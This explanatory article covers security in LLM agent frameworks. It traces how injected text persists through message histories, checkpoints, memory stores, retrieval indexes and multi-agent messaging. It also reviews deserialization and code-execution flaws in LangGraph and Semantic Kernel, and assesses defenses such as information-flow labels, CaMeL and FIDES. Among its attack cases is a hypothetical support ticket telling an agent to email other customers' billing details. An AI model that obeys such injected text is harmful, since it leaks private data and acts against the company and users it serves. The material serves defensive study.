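# Security Vulnerabilities in LLM Agent Frameworks and Prompt Injection Across Steps

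## How an agent framework carries text from one step to the next

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions over several steps and ordinary code carries them out. An agent framework is a software library or platform for building agents. The framework calls the model, runs the tools named in the model's output, such as a database search or an email function, and puts the results into the next model call. Companies use frameworks such as LangChain, LangGraph, Semantic Kernel, CrewAI and Langflow for customer support, research and internal office work.

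The security risks in these libraries come partly from prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and partly from older software flaws, such as unsafe loading of saved data. The two can combine because a framework passes text from one step to the next. Text that a stranger typed into a form can pass through a model, into a database and on to a second program, and a flaw anywhere on that route may let the stranger do far more than corrupt one answer.

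Text is easier to follow from one step to the next in an example where nobody intends harm. A customer of a software subscription company files a support ticket saying that the March invoice shows two charges. The customer asks for a refund of one charge and a reply by email. On Monday, an agent reads the ticket, writes a summary and saves it. On Tuesday, a second agent uses the summary to draft a reply.

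### What a model receives and returns

A language model takes in a sequence of text and returns more text. It retains nothing between calls, so a program must resend any earlier message that should affect the reply. Chat software therefore keeps a list of messages, each labeled by source: the system prompt, in which the developer describes the job, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of tools. Before each call, the software joins the list into one long sequence. The labels are only markers within that sequence, and models do not reliably separate instructions from data.

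The model's output is also text. To open a file or query a database, the model must produce a tool call, which is a structured request for the framework to run a named function with given arguments. Any effect outside the model comes from the framework running that function.

### The loop

LangChain's documentation page *Agents* describes an agent as a loop of model calls and tool calls that stops when the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a set limit. Its worked example, a shopping question, takes three model calls and two tool calls, the same as the support ticket.

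An employee asks the first agent to summarize ticket 4821 and save the summary. The framework sends the model the system prompt, the employee's request and descriptions of two tools, one for reading tickets and one for saving notes. The model returns a tool call to read ticket 4821. The framework runs the function and appends the result to the message list, which brings an outsider's text into the agent word for word.

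The framework now calls the model again with the whole list. If another company hosts the model, the ticket travels to that company's servers as well. This time the model returns a call to the saving tool, with the summary as its argument: the customer was charged twice in March, wants one charge refunded, and prefers email. The model has reworded the ticket, but the content still comes from the customer. The ticket came in as a tool result, while the framework records the message containing the summary as model output. The framework saves the note, the model replies that the job is done, and the loop ends.

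Failed tool calls also produce text. A sample error handler from LangChain catches the failure and copies the error text into a message for the model. Error messages often include the input that caused them, so part of a ticket can reach the model even when the tool could not process it.

Many agents do more than this one. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. In this scheme, simple tool-calling agents skip planning and reflection. The survey places three components outside the loop because they persist across it: memory, the interface to tools and the environment, and the channel agents use to message each other.

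### State, checkpoints and memory

State is everything the framework carries from one step to the next, including the message list and variables such as a user's settings or a count of tool calls. While the agent runs, the state is held in the computer's working memory and would be lost in a crash, so frameworks save copies of it, called checkpoints.

In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, a program is a graph whose nodes are steps. A component called a checkpointer saves a checkpoint after each round of steps, and by default each checkpoint holds the full state, not just the latest change. According to LangChain, a graph with two nodes in a row leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. If every model call and every tool call in the ticket example is one node run, Monday's work leaves seven checkpoints, and the last four contain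 the customer's message.

Checkpoints let a workflow resume after a failure, wait for a person's approval, or go back to an earlier point and try again. When it goes back, the steps before the chosen checkpoint do not run again, because the workflow uses their saved results. So the agent can work from Monday's copy of the ticket without opening the ticket again.

LangGraph groups checkpoints into threads, one for each conversation or task. New input does not clear a thread. If the employee returns to the same thread on Wednesday with an unrelated question, the customer's message is still in the state and goes to the model again unless the developer trims the message list.

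LangChain distinguishes LangGraph's checkpointers, which serve as short-term memory within one thread, from its stores, which hold long-term data such as preferences and facts across threads. The saving tool in the example writes to a store. On Tuesday, the second agent starts in a new thread with an empty state, looks up the notes on ticket 4821 and receives the summary as a tool result. It then drafts a reply to the customer without ever having opened the ticket.

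Agents can also pass text directly to one another, without storing it in between. Microsoft's (2026) announcement of Agent Framework 1.0 includes a short program in which a copywriter agent drafts a slogan and a reviewer agent has instructions to comment on the previous message, so the first model's output becomes the second model's input.

Text can also reach the model through retrieval. Many companies let agents search a collection of documents. Software cuts the documents into passages, indexes them by meaning and inserts the passages closest to a query into the model's input. If a company indexes old support tickets so that agents can find similar cases, one customer's message may appear months later in a task about another customer's invoice.

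By then the customer's words are in several places besides the ticket system, and deleting the ticket there would not touch any of them.

| Where the words are | In what form | What removes them |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's message list | Word for word, then also as a summary | The end of the run |
| Monday's checkpoints | The same | Deleting the thread or its old checkpoints |
| The long-term store | As a summary | Deleting or overwriting the note |
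| Tuesday's message list and checkpoints | As a summary | Deleting the second thread |
| The search index | Word for word, in passages | Taking the ticket out of the index |

LangChain advises developers to prune old checkpoints or set a retention policy, but the reasons it gives are storage costs and delays.

### Injection, deserialization and code execution

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the instructions to the agent, and indirect when the instructions arrive in content the agent reads, such as a web page, file, email or ticket. In the example, the employee is the user and the customer is an outsider, so a hostile ticket would be an indirect injection. The employee who started the task might never see it. The harmless ticket also contains a kind of instruction, the request for a reply by email, which the agent should respect, but grammar alone does not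 distinguish it from a request the company would refuse.

The program around the model holds its state as objects in working memory. To save a checkpoint, the framework serializes these objects, or turns them into bytes. To resume, it deserializes the bytes, or turns them back into objects. Deserializing plain text and numbers poses little danger. The risk comes from formats that also record what type of object to rebuild, because whoever wrote the bytes chose the type, and rebuilding some types runs code.

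LangGraph's default serializer uses JSON, a text format, and msgpack, a compact binary one. LangChain's *langgraph.checkpoint* reference page warns that this serializer accepts any Python type it finds in checkpoint data by default, and advises developers of new applications to restrict it to known safe types. It adds that an attacker who can write directly to the checkpoint database may be able to trigger code execution when the program loads the data. The support ticket cannot do this just by being stored in a checkpoint, because the framework saves and loads it as a string, whatever it says. An attacker would need another flaw that gives control over the stored bytes.

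Remote code execution is an attacker's ability to run their own code on someone else's machine. According to the security company Check Point, an attacker who can do this on an agent's server can get the keys for paid model services, every past conversation, the customer records that the agent can reach, and a foothold in the internal network. Check Point considers this a different class of event from a prompt injection that affects a single session.

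A prompt injection can be the first step towards taking over a server. Microsoft security researchers found a flaw, since fixed, in the company's Semantic Kernel framework. The framework inserted an argument supplied by the model into program code, then ran that code. Anyone who could influence the model's output could therefore change what the code did. The researchers attribute the flaw to the framework and its tools trusting the model's output, and say the model worked as designed.

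### How to read a vulnerability record

That flaw is listed as CVE-2026-26030 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known vulnerability its own number. The number starts with a year, which is not necessarily the year the flaw was discovered or fixed. Check Point reported three related flaws in LangGraph, one with a 2025 number and two with 2026 numbers.

A CVE record usually also lists the type of mistake, using a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). For example, CWE-502 is deserialization of untrusted data, CWE-94 is code injection, and CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which outside input alters a database query. Thousands of CVE records can share the same CWE category. The categories allow comparison across products, though two people may classify the same flaw differently.

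The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attack can be made over a network, whether it requires an account or some action by a victim, and how badly it would harm secrecy, correctness and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score. In version 3.1, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. The base score, which is the one usually published, does not account for how many installations meet the conditions for an attack or whether anyone has tried one. It also rates only one flaw at a time. Check Point explains that the worst outcome in the LangGraph case came from using two flaws together, which a reader who looks up only one of the records could miss.

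The affected and fixed versions are the most useful details for someone who runs the software, but they make sense only with the exact package name. Microsoft says CVE-2026-26030 affects the Python package of Semantic Kernel before version 1.39.4. A second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, affects the edition for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, before version 1.71.0. A .NET installation at version 1.50 is still vulnerable to the second flaw, even though its version number is higher than 1.39.4.

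An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-26030 only if the agent's search tool runs on one particular kind of document store in its default configuration and the attacker can influence what the agent reads. Many installations with the vulnerable version will not meet both conditions, but their owners should still upgrade because a later change to the agent could make it exploitable.

### The frameworks and how widely people use them

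LangChain is a library with a ready-made agent loop. LangGraph, from the same company, is a lower-level layer in which developers define the steps themselves. Version 1.0 of LangChain is built on LangGraph, so a flaw in LangGraph can affect people who never chose to use it. LangChain's *LangGraph overview* lists Klarna, Uber and J.P. Morgan among LangGraph's users.

Microsoft has three agent frameworks. Semantic Kernel connects models to business applications, while AutoGen came out of Microsoft Research for experimenting with arrangements of several agents (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft (2026) calls its Agent Framework the successor to both, and version 1.0 was released on April 3, 2026. The two older frameworks still get bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*.

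CrewAI is a Python framework for teams of agents with assigned roles, and its developers stress that its code is independent of LangChain. Google's Agent Development Kit lets developers combine specialized agents into hierarchies and has an option to make a tool wait for a person's confirmation. Langflow is a web application in which users build a workflow by connecting blocks on a screen. PyPI Stats' *langflow* lists LangChain and more than twenty of its add-on packages as requirements, so Langflow users depend on LangChain's code too.

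The usual measure of popularity is the number of downloads from PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. LangChain was downloaded 159.0 million times in the 30 days to early November 2026 (pepy.tech, *langchain*), and LangGraph 61.4 million times in the 30 days to the middle of that month (pepy.tech, *langgraph*). Semantic Kernel had 2.6 million downloads in a month, excluding its .NET edition (pepy.tech, *semantic-kernel*). Langflow had about 81,000 a month according to PyPI Stats, a different counter, but people can also install it by other means. CrewAI had 60,800 GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks, in November 2026 (Star History, *crewAIInc/crewAI*).

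These figures count downloads, not users. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls download counts "highly inaccurate" because local caches lower them, private mirrors can push them either way, and scripts inflate them. Much of the traffic comes from automated systems that reinstall every package each time a developer changes the code, though the exact share is uncertain. In *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant recalled a share above 80 percent from a conference talk, and another checked the slide and found 27 percent for a single day. Figures for individual packages in the same discussion ranged from 10 to 50 percent.

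Download counts can swing widely. Google's kit had 28.6 million downloads in 30 days in an earlier count from 2026, at pepy.tech's *google-adk*, and 10.0 million in a later count at pepy.tech that autumn. Such a drop could happen without any developers leaving, if a few large customers changed how their build systems fetch packages. Download counts also don't show whether the package ended up on a server that outsiders can reach. They are a poor measure of how many machines use the package, because a single download may serve a thousand machines and a test system that never handles a real ticket may download it a thousand times.

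## Why an injected instruction can outlast the step that read it

Suppose a dishonest customer also included an instruction in ticket 4821 to email other customers' billing details to an outside address. Monday's agent has no email tool, so it can't carry out the instruction. Tuesday's agent can send the replies it drafts, so the attack could succeed then if the summary kept the instruction and the second model follows it. This requires no bug in the framework, whose job is to carry text forward.

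### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which programmers solved with parameterized queries. The program sends the database command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never reads the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two problems is dangerous because a model has no separate place for the text. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the tokens before it, and instructions and data are both just tokens.

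Developers can train a model to favor their instructions, or mark the ticket as data. David C thinks these methods make attacks harder but impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks, and that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Since nobody can rule this out for a model, ordinary code should limit what the agent can do, and some jobs may be too risky to give to a language model. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, gave the same diagnosis six months later, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

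The argument rules out a guarantee. It gives no attack rate, and current models differ widely on that.

Semantic Kernel shows the limits of the older fix. Developers could write prompts with tags marking each message as system or user, and an ordinary parser split the prompt at those tags. An email inserted into the prompt could contain its own tags and forge a system message. Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) explains that the framework now encodes inserted text by default, so the parser treats any tags in it as plain characters. This prevents the forgery, but the framework then decodes the text and sends it to the model inside the user's message, and the model may still obey it.

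### Routes back into a model

An injected instruction persists most directly through the conversation history, which the framework resends with every model call. On Monday the model reads the ticket twice, once before it writes the summary and once before it reports that the job is done. It reads the ticket again for every further question in the same thread.

When the history grows too long for the model to take in, the framework has a model summarize the older part. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that ten agent programs, including LangChain, insert this summary as a user message. The ticket entered the history as a tool result, but anything the summary keeps from it is now labeled as the employee's message. Summarizing can also remove the phrasing that a filter would look for. The defense in *Memory Provenance Laundering in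 LLM Agents* (2026) therefore relies on a record of how far each source can be trusted, which must be preserved when a memory is written and when it is later retrieved.

Stored memory carries an instruction into new sessions. According to *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent may save an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original text is gone. *AdMem* (2026) notes that the agent writes the entry itself, so the attack no longer depends on trust in an outside document. Some designs insert memories into the system prompt, which models trust highly, at the start of each session. Defenses built for tool results miss text that arrives this way, according to *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026). Microsoft describes a hypothetical case, based on reports from outside researchers, in which an assistant reads a shared document with hidden instructions and does nothing at first,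 then writes the attacker's text into its memory days later during an unrelated conversation.

An injected instruction can persist through retrieval even if the agent has no memory. A hostile passage can stay in the search index until someone asks a question that resembles it, and the attacker does not need to know which session that will be. *Ground Truth First* (2026) calls injection through retrieved content the founding form of the attack.

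Tool descriptions accompany every model call, so an instruction hidden in one is present from the start of every run. The risk is greatest when another company supplies the tool. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) treats tool descriptions as trusted, like the user's messages, so its design doesn't protect against instructions hidden in them.

Saved state restores the message list unchanged, including the ticket. Files can also carry an injected instruction into a later session. Fei and colleagues mention project instruction files that an agent can edit and that the next session loads as a user message.

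When one agent calls another as a tool, the second treats the message as a request from its user. Text that the first agent handled as data can therefore reach the second as an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure boundary laundering.

Several of these routes also give the preserved text more authority. A sentence that came in as tool output returns as a user message or as part of the system prompt, and nothing in its wording shows that its role has changed.

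### Text that a model obeys and data that a program runs

People use phrases such as "poisoned state" for two different problems. In one, a malicious instruction remains in a message list or a note as ordinary text, and a model later reads and follows it. This attack works only some of the time. In the other, malicious bytes remain in a checkpoint or a cache, and ordinary code later runs them, for example while rebuilding a stored object. This attack doesn't depend on a model's response, so it works whenever the technical conditions hold.

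The two problems also need different fixes. A patch can fix an unsafe loader completely, but the hostile ticket stays in the thread after the upgrade. Deleting the thread removes the ticket without fixing the loader. Both problems are involved when a framework runs text that a model wrote, as in the Semantic Kernel flaw CVE-2026-26030.

Researchers have studied vulnerabilities in LLM agents very unevenly. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with the model's inputs, and 4.7% with the agent's actions, such as misusing tools or running injected code.

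### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Each reading gives a hostile instruction another chance. If every reading succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n readings fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 50, the chance is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. It first exceeds 50% at the 35th reading.

Repeated readings of a ticket are far from independent. The same model reads the same words, often with settings that make its output nearly repeatable, so an instruction that failed once will probably fail again for the same reason. If one hostile ticket in fifty works every time and the rest never do, the average success rate is again 2%, and the share of tickets that have worked at least once is still 2% after fifty readings. If one ticket in ten works a fifth of the time and the rest never do, the average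 rate is also 2%, but that share rises to about 10% after fifty readings. Whenever tickets differ in strength, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the danger from rereading one ticket.

Dependence can also raise the risk, because one successful injection may lead to later exposures. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six current models as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions and planted false details and instructions in the documents the models read. The outcome depended mostly on whether the model saved the planted item. Without a defense, the share of items saved and the share that later caused a wrong action differed by at most 15 percentage points for any model. *AdMem* describes how the attacker needs one successful injection and benefits from every later retrieval. The 64% figure therefore suits fifty separate attempts, such as fifty differently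 worded tickets, better than fifty readings of one ticket.

### Labels that travel with the text

One might hope that a careful enough filter could recognize a hostile record wherever it turned up. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any check that sees only text. Let p_L be the probability that the check allows a payment to the account named in a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it allows one to the account in a forged record. Then

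p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the check reads in the two cases, and TV is the total variation distance between them. It is 0 if the two look identical and 1 if they never overlap. When a forgery looks exactly like a real record, a check that accepts the real one must accept the forgery equally often.

Their experiments fit the theorem. When summarizing a conversation, leading models usually flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged a false account number written as plain data. In one test, the user named the payee and then asked the agent to pay the rent. When a program worked out the agent's permissions from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another. It never allowed that payment when it worked out the permissions from the user's own words.

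So the system has to record where text came from separately from the text itself. Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, is based on this idea. In its simplest form, each value is labeled trusted or untrusted, and a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is.

On Monday, the employee's request and the system prompt are trusted, so the model's first tool call is trusted too. That call returns the ticket, which is untrusted. Once the ticket is in the message list, the framework labels everything the model writes as untrusted, even an accurate summary. The rule is this strict because nobody can tell which input words shaped which output words, and "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone" (*From Agent Traces to Trust*, 2026).

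The framework saves the note together with its label. On Tuesday, the second agent starts in a clean, trusted state, looks up the note and becomes untrusted. If the email tool accepts only trusted requests, the framework blocks the message or asks an employee, even if the note still contains the hostile sentence and the model obeys it. If the store drops the label, Tuesday's agent treats the same words as trusted, and the framework no longer stops the email.

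A second kind of label covers secrecy by listing who may read a value. A result may go only to people on the lists of all its inputs. Suppose the agent consults an old ticket from customer B while answering customer A. Staff and A may read A's ticket, and staff and B may read B's, so only staff may read a reply based on both, and the agent cannot send it to A without supervision.

David C relays a short version of the trust rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The customer could not look up other people's billing details, so an agent that has read the customer's ticket should not be able to either.

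Another rule, Meta's Rule of Two, needs no labels. As Fogel summarized it for Poireault, an agent without human approval should have at most two of three properties in any session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Tuesday's agent has all three, since it has billing records, a customer's text and an email tool. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete because researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

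### Designs that restrict the agent's plan

Under the plain label rule, Tuesday's agent could never answer a customer without asking someone, because every answer depends on the customer's text. More elaborate designs are meant to let the agent do some things without asking. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six of them. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

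| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
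| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Change the content the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

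Most of the patterns assume an honest user, but context minimization is for cases where the user's own prompt may be hostile. The evidence for the patterns is their structure and ten worked case studies. Measurements of their drawbacks come from two systems with similar designs.

CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, follows the code-then-execute pattern. A planning model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text when the program calls it. The interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call. On Tuesday, the program might fetch the note, have the second model draft a reply, and send it to the address on file. A hostile note could ruin the wording of the reply but could not make the program send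 another email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which existing branch the program takes, but cannot create a new one. The policies keep secrets out of permitted emails. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that allows email would let a message containing secrets through, whereas CaMeL can check where the data in the message came from. These protections depend on the interpreter tracking every dependency, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current one can miss some that run through conditions.

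The guarantee also holds only within a single agent. In one demonstration, a database agent, a coordinator and a messaging agent each ran CaMeL, and the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. Text planted in the database ended up in the coordinator's message. The messaging agent treated that message as its user's request and planned an extra email to an outsider. The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends outside data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner cannot see.

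The tests covered five models, with 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even with no defense, though the researchers warn that attackers who adapt might succeed more often than the fixed attacks in these tests.

On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a larger drop for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard test set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL there, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Setup can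 affect such results substantially. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the planner must write code to read the output before seeing any.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model decides on each step after seeing the result of the last. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the model's context stays trusted. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have an isolated second model extract something from it. It can also limit the second model's answer to a narrow format, such as a yes or no to "does this ticket ask for a refund?" That answer may be false, but it can't contain an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it.

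Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Against an ordinary agent without checks, 152 injections succeeded. Hiding data in variables cut this to 21, and checking policies before tool calls cut it to zero. With the checks on, an ordinary agent that tracked labels was as secure as FIDES, so the advantage of FIDES is that it can still complete more tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

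| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Across the four groups, checks lowered the ordinary agent's average from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered 8 of the lost points. It did worse on travel, where the policy already allowed most of the tools and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points.

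The guarantee depends on correct labels and policies, and on trustworthy users and tool descriptions. It covers direct data flows, but an observer could still learn a little from which tools the agent calls.

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists two limits that matter for the support desk. The framework treats an unlabeled tool as trusted, so a developer who forgets to label the ticket reader gets no protection from hostile tickets. Once untrusted text enters the model's context, the framework also treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless someone removes that text.

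### Rules for what an agent remembers

Labels raise a further problem in memory, where systems merge old entries to save space. Motwani's experiment compared two ways of using labels. In one, the model received a label with each memory but could ignore it. In the other, the software prevented untrusted memories from starting actions and required the user's confirmation for any payment or message that relied on an untrusted value. A confirmed value then counted as the user's own statement.

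When the labels were shown but not enforced, 0% to 1% of planted items succeeded with four of the six models, but 15% succeeded with GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% with Llama 4 Maverick. When the labels were enforced, an item could succeed only if the simulated user approved a bad request. An owner who relies on visible labels depends on how the model responds to them, which may change with the next version.

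Without an attacker, enforcement reduced the share of requests completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. The share fell because 15 of the 105 requests in each run were the first to rely on a particular fact from an outside document, such as a supplier's bank account. The user had to be asked about each of those facts once, but not again. The number of questions therefore grows with the number of outside facts, and hardly at all with the number of requests.

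The least-trusted rule caused problems when the software merged memories. When it combined a user's statement with an untrusted note on the same subject, the result became untrusted, and cautious models asked the user the same question again. Three of these models completed only 70% to 75% of requests unaided under visible labels, fewer than under enforcement, which kept trusted and untrusted entries apart. Labels did make cleanup possible. After Motwani withdrew the hostile documents, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained in unlabeled memory, depending on the model, and none remained in labeled memory.

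These figures come from tests that used simple planted texts and a simulated user who always knew the right answer. A real employee might check a false account number against the hostile email that supplied it.

Fei and colleagues propose a related rule for summaries. The software tags the user's messages when they arrive and carries them forward word for word. The permission check reads only those messages, while the agent works from the summary. In 40 test runs with attacks, none of the attacker's actions succeeded. If the user leaves a detail to a document, as in "pay whatever the invoice says", the check still needs information about who wrote the invoice.

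### The objection that safe agents do less

People want agents that can read something and then decide what to do, and these designs restrict that ability. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, and they think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. In the CaMeL tests, most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Plans also become larger in less predictable settings. For agents that operate a computer desktop, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

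Microsoft's *Information-flow control* argues that labels give agents more autonomy, because the realistic alternative is a person approving every important action, which scales poorly and wears down that person's attention. With labels, the system can interrupt only when labels conflict. A coding agent that works only on public projects, or only on private ones, can run unattended. The system steps in when an agent that has read both a stranger's text and private code tries to post publicly.

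The reply is convincing for companies that already require approvals, but less so for those that let their agents act without them. Better models should recover some of the lost tasks, as the results for CaMeL and FIDES suggest, but only those lost to poor planning. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES blocked told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Blocking them was correct under the policy, and would still be correct with a stronger model. Someone has to decide in advance which actions an outsider's text may trigger. For example, the software company might let a ticket open a refund request but require an employee to approve the payment.

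## Experiments on injected text across steps, memory and agents

Experiments are needed to measure how often an agent follows an injected instruction, such as one to send out billing details. Researchers typically build a simulated workplace, hide an instruction in something the agent will read, give the agent an ordinary job and check whether it followed the hidden instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work. Most researchers also count how many ordinary jobs the agent completes, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would look safe.

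### Injections within one task

Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, the test set used to produce the FIDES results. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security cases. Each case pairs a task, such as summarizing unread email, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, an email was sent or money was transferred, so scoring doesn't rely on another model. The attacker's goal must also be achievable, so researchers test it by giving it to the agent as a normal request.

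Each AgentDojo case covers a single job, so the benchmark can't measure risks from what an agent leaves behind for later jobs. AgentDyn, a later test set described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer jobs in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some of its outside text contains instructions that the agent ought to follow, so a defense that made agents ignore every instruction in a document would lose points.

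Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested whether an injection's success depends on how far into a task it appears. The experiment used LangGraph's ready-made agent with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 20 scenarios that each needed three tool calls. Rashidi placed the injection in the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool result. The attack success rate was 60% for the first position, 20% for the second, 10% for the third and 0% for the fourth and fifth, but many runs ended before the agent reached the hostile text.

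| Tool result with the injection | Runs that reached it, of 20 | Runs that obeyed it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 |
| Second | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 7 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 |

Among the runs that reached the injected text, 67% obeyed it when it was in the first tool result and 57% when it was in the second. Most of the drop in successful attacks between those two positions therefore came from fewer runs reaching the text. The later positions have too few runs to show whether the model became more resistant. Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks. That may be true of these short tasks, but a support agent that looks up the customer's account before opening the ticket would encounter the injected text in its second result.

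The same injected instruction succeeded between 25% and 75% of the time, depending on its wording. Rashidi compared each new wording only with the original, which had succeeded 60% of the time, and found no statistically significant difference. However, the two extremes, 5 of 20 and 15 of 20, differ significantly from each other (p ≈ 0.004, Fisher's exact test). The success rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the 100 injections in the same scenarios, partly because it called fewer tools.

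### Results for models from 2026

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by a model it had trained for the purpose. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded more often, with rates of 3.77% against Sol and, among two other versions of GPT-5.6, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure the chance that a company using the model will suffer a breach.

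Anthropic reported no successful attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rates for two other Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were 2.6% and 2.8%. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect injection. All these results predate Claude Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

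Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but the true rate may not be zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also look for attacks that work, so they could succeed more often than a random sample would suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar caution about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

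The browser result also comes from Anthropic's own software. A developer who runs the same model in LangGraph benefits from its training, but has to supply any safeguards that Anthropic places around it.

### Text planted in memory

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens after the session in which an agent reads hostile text. The experiments used Nanobot, an open-source personal assistant that keeps two files between sessions. One holds memories, which Nanobot adds to the system prompt. The other holds scheduled tasks, and a timer starts the agent every 30 minutes to carry them out, even if the user is asleep.

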